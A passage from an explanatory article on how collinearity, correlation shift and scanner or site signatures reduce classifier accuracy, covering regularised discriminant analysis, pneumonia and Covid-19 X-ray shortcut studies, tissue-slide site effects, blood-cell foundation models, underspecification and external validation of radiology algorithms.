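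How much a new camera reduces accuracy depends on whether its errors affect length and width equally. If the noise were the same in both, for instance because the camera's distance from the tooth varied a little, accuracy would be 73%. An offset of 0.3 in both measurements also leaves accuracy at 73%, but an offset of 0.3 in length and −0.3 in width cuts it to 60%.

### Unstable weights

An analyst has to estimate the correlation and the class differences. With 25 teeth per species, the estimated correlation will typically be between 0.93 and 0.96. Even within this narrow range, the weights change from 2.58 and −1.70 at 0.93 to 4.18 and −3.32 at 0.96. Errors in the estimated class differences add to the uncertainty. If the sample difference in width were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the weights would be 4.41 and −3.59. Altogether, the weight for length has a standard error of about 1.2, compared with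 about 0.4 if length and width were uncorrelated.

The usual measure of this effect is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a variable's variation that the other variables predict. For the teeth it is 10.3, so collinearity makes the standard errors roughly 3.2 times larger. Dormann and colleagues list 10 as the customary warning level. They also list the condition number, the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, with a warning level of 30. For the teeth it is 6.2, so only the variance inflation factor exceeds its warning level.

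The instability of the weights barely affects accuracy on teeth measured with the old camera, which averages about 73% when the weights are estimated from 25 teeth per species. A sample that makes the weight for length too large also makes the weight for width too negative, and because length and width rise and fall together, the two errors mostly cancel in the score. The weights estimated at correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 classify 68% and 66% of teeth correctly with the noisy camera. Both sets classify 74% correctly with the old camera, so data from that camera cannot be used to tell which set will be more accurate with the noisy one.

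Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, traces the problem to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its uncorrelated directions. The directions with the smallest eigenvalues dominate the score, and estimates from small samples are too low for these eigenvalues and too high for the largest.

Friedman adds that this bias is greatest when the true variances are nearly equal, so collinearity does not cause it. Collinearity instead creates directions with very little variation to begin with, such as length minus width, where a small amount of measurement noise is large compared with the spread.

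### Adding a constant to the diagonal

Friedman's remedy is to shrink the estimated covariance matrix towards one with equal variances and no correlations:

(1 − γ)Σ + γcI

Here c is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and γ lies between 0 and 1. When the classes share one covariance matrix, Friedman calls this the LDA counterpart of ridge regression, which adds a constant to the diagonal in ordinary regression. In the tooth example, adding 0.1 to each variance gives the same classifications as setting γ to 0.09. The weights shrink to 1.41 for length and −0.59 for width. Accuracy is 72% with the original camera and 69% with the noisy one, compared with 74% and 67% for plain LDA.

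The gain occurs because independent noise with a variance of 0.1 adds exactly 0.1 to each variance and leaves the covariance between length and width unchanged. The regularised matrix is therefore the true covariance matrix of the noisy data, and it gives the best possible weights for the new camera. With the original camera, these weights lower accuracy by two points and make the predictions underconfident, with a calibration slope of 1.30.

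Too much regularisation lowers accuracy. Adding 1 to each variance gives 68% with the original camera and 67% with the noisy one, both worse than using length alone. The method also assumes that the noise is independent and of similar size in every variable. If the new camera's noise were identical in length and width, adding 0.1 to each variance would give 71%, compared with 73% for plain LDA.

Friedman chooses the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, trying 25 to 50 combinations of two settings and keeping the one with the lowest error. One setting is γ, and the other controls how far the classes share one covariance matrix. This finds a good combination for new cases measured in the same way. Friedman expects it to choose little shrinkage when the cases in every class far outnumber the variables. A laboratory with thousands of teeth from one camera would therefore get weights close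 to 3.44 and −2.56, and its accuracy would still fall to 67% with the noisy camera. Choosing a better setting requires a separate estimate of the noise, such as from repeated measurements of the same teeth.

### When correlations stay the same

There is a good argument that collinearity does not matter for prediction. LDA classifies every tooth identically whether the analyst enters length and width or their sum and difference. Within each species the sum and difference are uncorrelated, so collinearity depends partly on how the analyst expresses the measurements. Dormann and colleagues accept that a model predicts new cases reliably if those cases lie within the range of the training data and the collinearity stays the same.

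Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*, tested the argument with simulated patients based on 740 people who had radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The models predicted two complications, dry mouth and difficulty swallowing, from 7 to 43 variables that included the radiation doses to nearby organs. The researchers ran each simulation with moderate collinearity (a median variance inflation factor of 5 or 7) and with high collinearity (43). They trained eight kinds of model on samples of 592 patients, tested them on 10,000 new patients and repeated the process 100 times. Collinearity had no visible effect on the AUC or calibration of any method, even with only two events per variable.

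Unpenalised logistic regression did estimate the weights less accurately when collinearity was high. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets some to zero, also selected variables less consistently from one sample to the next. Leeuwenberg and colleagues therefore advise against letting the data choose among highly correlated variables, because readers may wrongly conclude that the omitted ones are unimportant.

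Leeuwenberg and colleagues point out that their study did not test the effect of changed correlations, because the test patients came from the same distribution as the training patients. But the way doctors use these models can itself change the correlations. Planning software adjusts the radiation dose to minimise the predicted risk, and the researchers warn that a zero or negative weight could steer radiation towards a vulnerable organ. After this adjustment, the doses to different organs no longer vary together as they did in the training patients, so weights that predicted well before may no longer do so.

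*Understanding the collinearity problem in regression and discriminant analysis* (Næs and Mevik, 2001) does treat collinearity as a problem for classification accuracy. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a variable that nearly duplicates another and adds almost nothing to Δ lowers accuracy in a small sample, just as an irrelevant uncorrelated variable does.

### Correlation shift

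If only the correlation between length and width changes, plain LDA loses accuracy when the correlation falls and gains accuracy when it rises. Accuracy falls from 74% to 67% when the correlation drops from 0.95 to 0.85, to 60% at 0.5 and to 58% at zero. It improves to 80% when the correlation rises to 0.99, because the two measurements then cancel each other's variation more completely. Collinearity in the training data made the weights large, but the loss comes from the later change in correlation.

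Dormann and colleagues used 4,000 simulated datasets to vary the degree of collinearity separately from the change in correlations. Each dataset had 1,000 cases and 21 variables, 20 of them in four clusters of five. Collinearity within the clusters was set at one of eight levels. The outcome was a continuous quantity, not a class, and depended on the variables in one of five ways, from a single straight line to curves with interactions. The researchers applied 23 methods and tested each model on new data in which the correlations were the same, slightly stronger, slightly weaker, weaker only at high values, or absent.

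Most methods predicted well when the correlations stayed the same, and slightly stronger or weaker correlations generally did little harm. Errors grew substantially when the correlations disappeared or weakened only at high values, and they grew more when the training data had been more collinear. The only models that stayed accurate under every shift were those for which the researchers specified the correct form of the relation in advance and estimated only its coefficients. Dormann and colleagues concluded that predictions for data with a new correlation structure are unreliable unless the analyst understands the underlying mechanism well.

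They deliberately simulated severe shifts, and real ones may be milder. In weather records from four American cities, the correlation between daily temperature and rainfall shifted by as much as 0.2 over the decades and sometimes changed sign. The correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air, about 0.8, varied by only around 0.1. Dormann and colleagues attribute this stability to a direct causal link between the two. But in the tooth example, a change of 0.1 is enough to remove the entire benefit of measuring width.

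Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, looked for the same effects in real data. They used Maxent, a popular program that predicts where a species can live from the climate at places where people have recorded it. They modeled 31 mammal species (22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials). For each species they picked up to four of 19 climate variables at random, sometimes requiring that no pair have a correlation above 0.7. They divided the records into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth. Some divisions followed a checkerboard pattern, which kept training and test places close together. Others used separate geographic blocks, so the model had to predict for a new region. This gave 4,928 models.

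Moving to a new region lowered the AUC by 0.05, from about 0.69, and the share of known locations that the model recognised by 8 percentage points, from about 90%. Leaving out highly correlated variables did not change either figure. Feng and colleagues then related performance to three quantities: the average correlation among the variables in the training region, the average change in those correlations between regions, and how unfamiliar the climate of the new region was. The coefficient for the average correlation was 0.00. An increase of one standard deviation in either the change in correlations or the unfamiliarity of the climate was associated with a 0.01 lower AUC.

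These effects are small associations, so they do not prove that the change in correlations caused the loss. Feng and colleagues measured correlation shift as the mean absolute difference between the two correlation matrices, which may understate the problem because it weights every pair of variables equally. In the tooth example, a drop in correlation from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers accuracy by seven points. A drop from 0.3 to 0.2 would have left accuracy at 71%, although the measured shift would be the same.

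Maxent also penalises complex models by default, so it would probably not have given near-duplicate variables the large opposite weights that plain LDA does. Feng and colleagues say this is why removing correlated variables did not help. Their result is therefore good evidence about Maxent but weaker evidence about unregularised classifiers. They still expect correlation shift to affect other algorithms, because it depends on the data, not the method.

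### Choosing a remedy

The table compares five ways of using length and width. Each classifier's weights stay fixed while the data change, and only the noisy camera changes the variances.

| Classifier | Weights (length, width) | Original data | Noise of variance 0.1 | Correlation 0.85 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LDA | 3.44, −2.56 | 74% | 67% | 67% | 58% |
| LDA with 0.1 added to each variance | 1.41, −0.59 | 72% | 69% | 70% | 63% |
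| Length alone | 1, 0 | 69% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| First principal component | 1, 1 | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| First partial least squares factor | 1, 0.7 | 67% | 67% | 68% | 73% |

Dropping one of two correlated variables is the simplest remedy. Here it lowers accuracy by five points under the original conditions, but accuracy then hardly changes when the conditions do. In Dormann and colleagues' simulations, keeping the better predictor from each pair with a correlation above 0.7 was among the most accurate methods under every kind of shift. They caution that their design favoured this method, because in four of the five relations at most one variable per cluster affected the outcome, so dropping the rest lost little. Dropping a variable may do more harm with shape data, since the distance between two neighbouring landmarks can be what distinguishes two species, and dropping either landmark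 discards it.

Analysts who use principal components usually keep only those with the most variation, which Nørgaard (2006) describes as a common step before LDA for collinear spectra. But the amount of variation in a component does not indicate how useful it is for classification. In the tooth example, the first component is length plus width and has 97.5% of the variation within species. It gives an accuracy of only 67%, because more than half of the separation between the species is in length minus width.

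Keeping both components restores the 74% but also the sensitivity to noise, because LDA on all the components is the same classifier as LDA on the original variables. The protection therefore depends on how many components are kept. *Geometric morphometrics and machine learning from three-dimensional facial scans* describes a typical way of choosing this number. To predict which patients would be difficult to ventilate through a mask, the researchers reduced 9,578 points on each face and neck to principal components, tried LDA with 1 to 50 of them, and kept the number with the highest leave-one-out AUC. This is reasonable for new patients scanned in the same way. But it can keep components with very little variation if they help in the existing scans, and a noisier scanner would disturb those components most.

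Principal components are also uncorrelated only in the data that produced them. Dormann and colleagues computed them for a satellite image of farmland in southern Portugal. The first two components had a correlation of zero over the whole image, but they were often correlated within small windows, in patterns that changed with window size. Feng and colleagues make the same objection to using components to predict for a new region or time. But *Evaluating collinearity effects on species distribution models* (De Marco and Nóbrega, 2018) recommends components, both to control collinearity and as a more objective way to choose variables for many species at once. In Dormann and colleagues' simulations, regression on principal components was no better than ordinary regression under severe collinearity. The conflicting advice probably reflects differences in where the useful information lay, so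 neither result shows whether components will help with a new dataset.

Partial least squares also combines the variables into a few factors, but it uses the class to choose them. Its first factor weights each variable by its covariance with the class, which gives weights of 1 and 0.7 in the tooth example. According to Helland, the method deals with collinearity in much the same way as principal components do, and simulations suggest it needs fewer factors to reach its lowest error. Using one factor avoids large opposite weights, and using all of them gives plain LDA again. Under severe collinearity, Dormann and colleagues found it only marginally better than ordinary regression, and it predicted less well than the best methods once the correlations had disappeared.

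Shrinkage methods such as ridge keep all the variables and limit the size of their weights. Ridge was one of the few methods in Dormann and colleagues' study that kept its errors low even when the training data were highly collinear and the test data had no correlations. Ridge can also help when conditions don't change, if the sample is small. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports a simulation with seven variables, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.8. With three events per variable, the median AUC was 0.862 without a penalty, 0.868 with the lasso and 0.872 with ridge. The lasso may do less well because it tends to pick an arbitrary subset of the correlated variables, while ridge spreads the weight among them. Leeuwenberg and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between lasso and ridge, so the advantage of ridge on unchanged data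 is small at best.

In the tooth example, ridge with 0.1 added to each variance works well when the correlation falls moderately. At a correlation of 0.85, it is almost as accurate as any linear classifier could be. If the correlation disappears, its accuracy drops to 63%, because the weight for width is still negative when it should be positive. The sum of length and width would then be 73% accurate, although it was less accurate than length alone under the original conditions. An analyst who has measured some of the same specimens under both sets of conditions can estimate how much the correlations will change and choose a remedy on that basis.

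## Classifiers that learn the scanner or site

In the tooth example, the correlation between two measurements changed. Pooling data from several sites can also create a correlation between site and class, which may not hold in new data.

### How the site becomes a clue

Each site's data has distinctive features that do not help a doctor make a diagnosis and that people often overlook. Hospitals mark the left or right side of an X-ray with metal tokens of different styles, laboratories stain tissue more or less strongly, and imaging systems compress files in different ways.

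Disease rates also differ between sites, and even between machines in one hospital. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 17,993 chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain. Pneumonia was present in 6.1% of the images from Philips machines and 2.0% of those from another manufacturer's machines. Ranking these patients by the make of the machine, without looking at the images, would give an AUC of 0.64 for pneumonia.

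Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the labels, and a site's signature is often easier to detect than the disease. At a new site, that signature is missing or is linked to a different disease rate, so the classifier's predictions get worse.

Suppose two scanners supply equal numbers of images. A scanner detector identifies the scanner without error and labels every image from the scanner with more disease as positive. A second classifier also uses the input from the earlier worked example, which separates the classes by two standard deviations and is 84% accurate alone. It adds the log-odds of disease on the image's scanner to the score from that input.

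| Disease rate on scanner A | Disease rate on scanner B | Accuracy of the scanner detector | Accuracy of input and scanner combined | Combined accuracy if both rates become 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 85% | 84% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 93% | 72% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With rates of 90% and 10% at the two scanners, cross-validation on images from both would give an accuracy of 93%. If the rates then became equal, the combined classifier would be 12 points less accurate than one using only the input, and if they swapped, its accuracy would be 51%. With rates of 100% and 0%, the classifier does not need the input. Moccetti and colleagues created this situation by giving each river its own operator.

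The 93% is still a correct estimate if the two scanners keep receiving the same mix of patients. But knowing the scanner only helps rank patients from different scanners against each other. Among patients from scanner A, it adds the same amount to every score, so the AUC is 0.92 with or without it.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first test of whether neural networks that read X-rays still work in other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of NIH images and 1.0% of Indiana images. Labeling may explain part of this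 gap, because Mount Sinai X-rays counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of 22,062 NIH images and 99.98% of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

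Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on a mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai patients. A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same mixture, but only 0.805 among the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among the NIH patients. Networks trained on one hospital did about as well on that hospital's patients, with 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. The high AUC on the mixture therefore came largely from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which does not help a doctor who works in only one of the hospitals.

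The pooled network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, much lower than the estimated 0.931 but higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the two networks each trained on a single hospital. Pooling may therefore have helped in the new hospitals, even though it made the accuracy estimate far too high. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so these differences are uncertain.

To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixture and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. With the rates reversed, it was 0.849 on the mixture and 0.683 in Indiana. The confidence intervals for the Indiana results overlap, but the AUC there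 was lower in all four unbalanced samples than in the balanced one.

Training within a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency images.

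### Covid-19 and perfect confounding

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of Covid-19 patients were scarce, and many researchers took them from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated a typical dataset of this kind by combining 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore identified the class perfectly, as in the 100% and 0% row of the table.

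Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost as much, so network size did not explain the loss. Differences in labelling were also an unlikely cause, because the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 in it.

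They then tested whether the networks used the signatures. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of Covid-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

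Taking all the images from a single region did not prevent this failure. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on 96,270 negative images from one hospital in Valencia and 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images and poorly on the other dataset.

Testing a classifier at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. In both datasets, patients' positions in the image differed in a similar way between positive and negative cases, so networks could use position as a clue in either. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This estimate is rough because they could not measure how much the clues that carried over had contributed.

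*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that check whether positive and negative images differ in sharpness or contrast. The detectors found both differences in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But a dataset can pass this test and still have other shortcuts, such as differences in markers or positioning.

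Several hospitals had installed at least one of these models, COVID-Net, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where DeGrave worked. It is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution contribute both positive and negative cases. When site and class coincide perfectly, statistical corrections cannot separate them. Adversarial training, for example, would make a network discard information about the class along with the site.

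### Site signatures in tissue slides

The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public archive of more than 20,000 digital tissue slides from many hospitals. Researchers have used it to train networks that predict mutations, survival and other features. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, examined slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. They found that networks could identify which hospital had submitted a slide, with an average AUC from 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer.

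Differences between patients explain little of a network's ability to identify the hospital from slides, because a network that used clinical characteristics instead of images had an average AUC of only 0.623. Correcting the slides' colours reduced this ability only modestly, and the AUC stayed above 0.85 with every method. Howard and colleagues also added an artificial staining fault to 23 of 69 slides from one hospital. A network could still pick out the altered slides after colour correction, with an AUC of at least 0.934.

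To find out how much the signatures inflated published results, the researchers predicted 58 features with two kinds of cross-validation. Standard cross-validation spreads each hospital's slides over all the folds. Preserved-site cross-validation keeps each hospital's slides in one fold, and an optimisation method groups the hospitals so that every fold has a similar mix of classes.

Keeping all of a hospital's data in the same cross-validation fold lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and the change ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features that standard cross-validation had found predictable, 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, and for a mutation in the gene RHOA in head and neck cancer it fell from 0.733 to 0.470. Some of these mutations are rare, so chance may account for part of the change.

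The average loss has two causes, because a network tested on a new hospital can no longer use the shortcut and also encounters unfamiliar staining. Results for features that visibly alter the tissue help to separate the two. Keeping each hospital's slides together when splitting the data hardly affected predictions of tumour grade in kidney cancer or oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer. Unfamiliar staining therefore probably did little harm in those cancers, and the collapse in accuracy for ancestry in breast cancer came mostly from losing the shortcut.

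The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with standard cross-validation wrongly predicted African ancestry for its European patients more often than networks trained with preserved-site cross-validation. This result would be expected if the networks had linked the hospital's staining to ancestry, but the comparison covers only 20 patients, three of them European.

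### Encoding and reliance

A network can contain information about the scanner or site without using it to predict the class. Before its final layer, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation or embedding. The representation encodes the scanner if another classifier can predict the scanner from it. The final classifier relies on the scanner if its predictions change when that information changes.

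Representations can encode the site even if the network was not trained on medical images. *Biased data, biased AI* tested two networks with the same structure on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in The Cancer Genome Atlas. The representations of a network trained on everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and those of a network trained to recognise cancer types did so with more than 86%. The first network could not have learned to use hospitals as a clue to cancer, because its training included neither.

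In the two-scanner example, the scanner is one of the two inputs to the combined classifier. If the disease rate is 50% on both scanners, the classifier gives the scanner a weight of zero, so it does not rely on the scanner even though the inputs encode it perfectly.

To test whether a representation encodes the scanner, researchers train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict the scanner from the representation. The data from each scanner needs the same mix of classes, or the probe could score well by recognising the class. To test whether the original classifier relies on the scanner information, they change that information and keep everything else the same, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers. Another method deletes the scanner information from the representation and retrains the final classifier. If accuracy on other scanners improves, the original classifier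 was probably relying on that information in a harmful way.

### Blood cells on four kinds of equipment

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, used images of white blood cells to test both encoding and reliance. They took 15 foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on broad collections of images, and kept their weights fixed. They trained only a logistic regression on the models' representations to sort the cells into five types.

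The training images came from a set of 10,298 cells photographed with one type of scanner. The test images were held-out cells from the same set and cells from three other public datasets, Matek, MLL23 and Raabin, which used other equipment. Raabin's images came from a smartphone attached to a microscope. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each cell type. F1 combines the share of cells of a given type that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that type that are correct.

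The scores were 0.98–0.997 on the original data, but fell to 0.357–0.648 on Matek, 0.386–0.704 on MLL23, and 0.248–0.450 on Raabin. The researchers split the data by image and not by patient, so leakage may have made the original scores slightly too high, but any such effect would be tiny compared with the fall.

Scores on the original data also poorly predicted which network would do best on the new datasets. DinoBloom-L, a network trained on blood cells, ranked first on the original data but tenth on MLL23. The rank correlation between original and new scores was 0.62 for Matek, 0.43 for Raabin and 0.27 for MLL23. DinoBloom's training data included all three new datasets, so its scores on them are not a clean test.

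Sharma and Tapadiva tested how well the representations in 11 of the networks encoded the scanner. They took 79 cells of each type from each of the four datasets, so that every dataset had the same mix. A probe identified the dataset with an average accuracy of 99.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy was still 99.0% when all the cells were of one type. A similar probe identified the cell type with an average accuracy of 89.1%. Since every network encoded the scanner almost perfectly, this encoding could not explain why some networks lost more accuracy than others.

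To test whether the classifier relied on differences between datasets, the researchers removed the three directions in each representation along which the datasets differed most, then retrained the logistic regression on the original data. Scores on the other datasets rose by 0.063 on average, and scores on the original data did not change. The table gives results for some of the networks. DINOv2 and CLIP are general image networks, and BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical images and text.

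| Network | Original data | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin | Average gain on other datasets after removing scanner directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 0.988 | 0.505 | 0.634 | 0.248 | 0.145 |
| CLIP-L | 0.986 | 0.557 | 0.568 | 0.290 | 0.129 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.991 | 0.555 | 0.588 | 0.315 | 0.126 |
| DinoBloom-S | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
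| BiomedCLIP | 0.980 | 0.410 | 0.526 | 0.280 | about 0 |

This reliance can't have come from a link between scanner and class, because all the training images came from one dataset. The logistic regression had given weight to directions that helped a little within the original data and along which images happened to differ between scanners. A new scanner shifted every cell along those directions. Even the largest gain recovered only part of the loss. With DinoBloom-B, a medium-sized version of the network, the classifier labelled 57% of the lymphocytes in MLL23 as neutrophils and only 16% correctly. Removing the scanner directions did little for the DinoBloom networks, so their errors must have had other causes.

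Sharma and Tapadiva also measured how far the directions that separate the cell types overlapped with those that separate the scanners. The overlap was only 3% to 16%, and it did not predict how much a network's score dropped (the rank correlation was −0.03). With only 11 networks, the test could have missed a moderate relation. The lack of a relation is still plausible, because the measure leaves out how far a new scanner shifts the cells, and a large shift can lower the score a lot even when the overlap is small.

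The classifiers were also far too confident on the new data. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.004 to 0.35. Rescaling the confidence with 32 labelled cells from the new dataset reduced the gap to 0.09, but rescaling fitted on the original data hardly helped.

Another remedy, which needs no labels, subtracts the average representation of the new cells and divides by their spread, which removes a constant shift between scanners. When most of the new cells were neutrophils, the average mainly reflected that cell type, and the adjustment lowered scores by 0.07 to 0.08. Giving each predicted cell type equal weight in the average solved most of this problem. Scores then rose by a mean of 0.059 and improved in all 18 combinations of dataset and cell mix, though some individual networks still did worse.

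### Underspecification

Removing the scanner directions improved scores on other scanners but didn't change scores on the original scanner, so held-out images from the original scanner could not have shown which classifier was better. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that are equally accurate on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

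For example, suppose two inputs have identical values in every training image, and each separates the classes by two standard deviations. A classifier with weights 2 and 0 gives the same scores as one with weights 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, and all three are 84% accurate. A new scanner then adds one standard deviation to the second input only. The classifier with weights 2 and 0 stays at 84%, the one with 1 and 1 falls to 81%, and the one with 0 and 2 falls to 74%.

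D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training copies of the same network that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the initial weights. In one experiment, 50 copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of these photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

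They also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation was still significant in a test that accounted for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but clearly differently on the new one.

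In an underspecified problem, a classifier that doesn't use the shortcut scores as well as one that does, and researchers can look for it by testing several candidates under other conditions. In a structural conflict, the most accurate classifier on the original data has to use the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of skin images in which doctors had drawn ink around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the best classifier for these images would use the ink. The pneumonia study is similar, because a classifier that ignored the hospital would do worse on the pooled data. To avoid the shortcut in such cases, researchers have to change the data or accept a lower score.

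This variation also makes published comparisons less reliable. If two trained copies of one model can differ significantly, a similar difference between two models is weak evidence that one design is better. DeGrave told Physics World that researchers often publish instructions for making a model instead of the trained model, and that following them can produce a range of models because training is partly random. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines claims that one medical imaging model beats another, and adds the variation between random seeds to an existing estimate of how likely such claims are to be false.

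Stammel and colleagues tried to predict how classifiers with similar validation scores would respond to a new scanner. They trained three network designs with three random seeds each on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, tested them on X-rays from another's, and then swapped the manufacturers. Testing on original images with altered contrast, sharpness or brightness predicted the real changes in performance poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.13 for the best method. Images that a generative model had altered to look as if they came from the other scanner gave better predictions, with a correlation of 0.49. But performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, so part of this correlation comes from predicting whether performance would fall or rise, not from identifying the most robust classifier.

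## How much accuracy falls on new scanners, sites and devices

Pneumonia detectors, Covid-19 networks and blood-cell classifiers all did worse on data from elsewhere, but researchers often single out such cases because they fail. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) estimates the usual loss from 83 studies that tested deep learning algorithms for radiology on external data. The studies came from a PubMed search covering January 2015 to April 2021. Of the 86 algorithms they tested, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

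If external data made no systematic difference, about 43 of the 86 algorithms would have scored lower on it by chance. The actual number was 70, which is strong evidence of a real loss. The loss was often modest, though, since 44 of the 86 lost less than 0.05 or nothing.

New equipment explains only part of the fall. Developers often keep the version of an algorithm that scores best on their own data, which makes the internal score too high. The patients and labels also usually change along with the scanner. The external datasets were typically smaller, as Yu and colleagues note, so chance affected those scores more. In a test on 50 patients with a disease and 50 without, an algorithm with a true AUC of 0.85 scores 0.80 or less about one time in ten.

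No characteristic of the studies explained the size of the fall. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes the reviewers as surprised that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that contributed to it had a significant effect. The 86 algorithms were for different organs and diseases and were assessed with different performance measures, which could easily hide a moderate effect, so the finding is weak evidence against collecting data from many hospitals.

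Several algorithms did better on the external data, but Yu and colleagues warn that this does not prove robustness. In the study with the largest gain, the external data were a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward cases. Markers or text on an image can also reveal the diagnosis.

Meta-analyses that pool separate studies find smaller differences. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, the pooled AUC was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.91–0.95) in 15 studies that tested within their own sample and 0.90 (0.87–0.92) in eight with external validation. Sensitivity was six percentage points lower in the external group, and specificity was two points higher. For classifiers that detect macular degeneration from eye photographs, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* found a sensitivity of 0.91 in nine studies with external validation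 and 0.90 in five without.

These comparisons are between different groups of classifiers, so they can't show how much accuracy any single classifier lost. They are also imprecise. The eye meta-analysis had only two studies of smartphone photographs, with a pooled specificity of 0.85 and an interval from 0.49 to 0.97, compared with a specificity of 0.93 for desktop cameras.

### Large losses on mammograms

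Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification*, tested six networks, three published by other researchers and three of their own. All six had trained on the Digital Database for Screening Mammography, some with other data added. On the validation images, the published networks had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.95, and the team's own had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.79. On three external datasets, all six had AUCs between 0.44 (0.43–0.45) and 0.65 (0.64–0.66).

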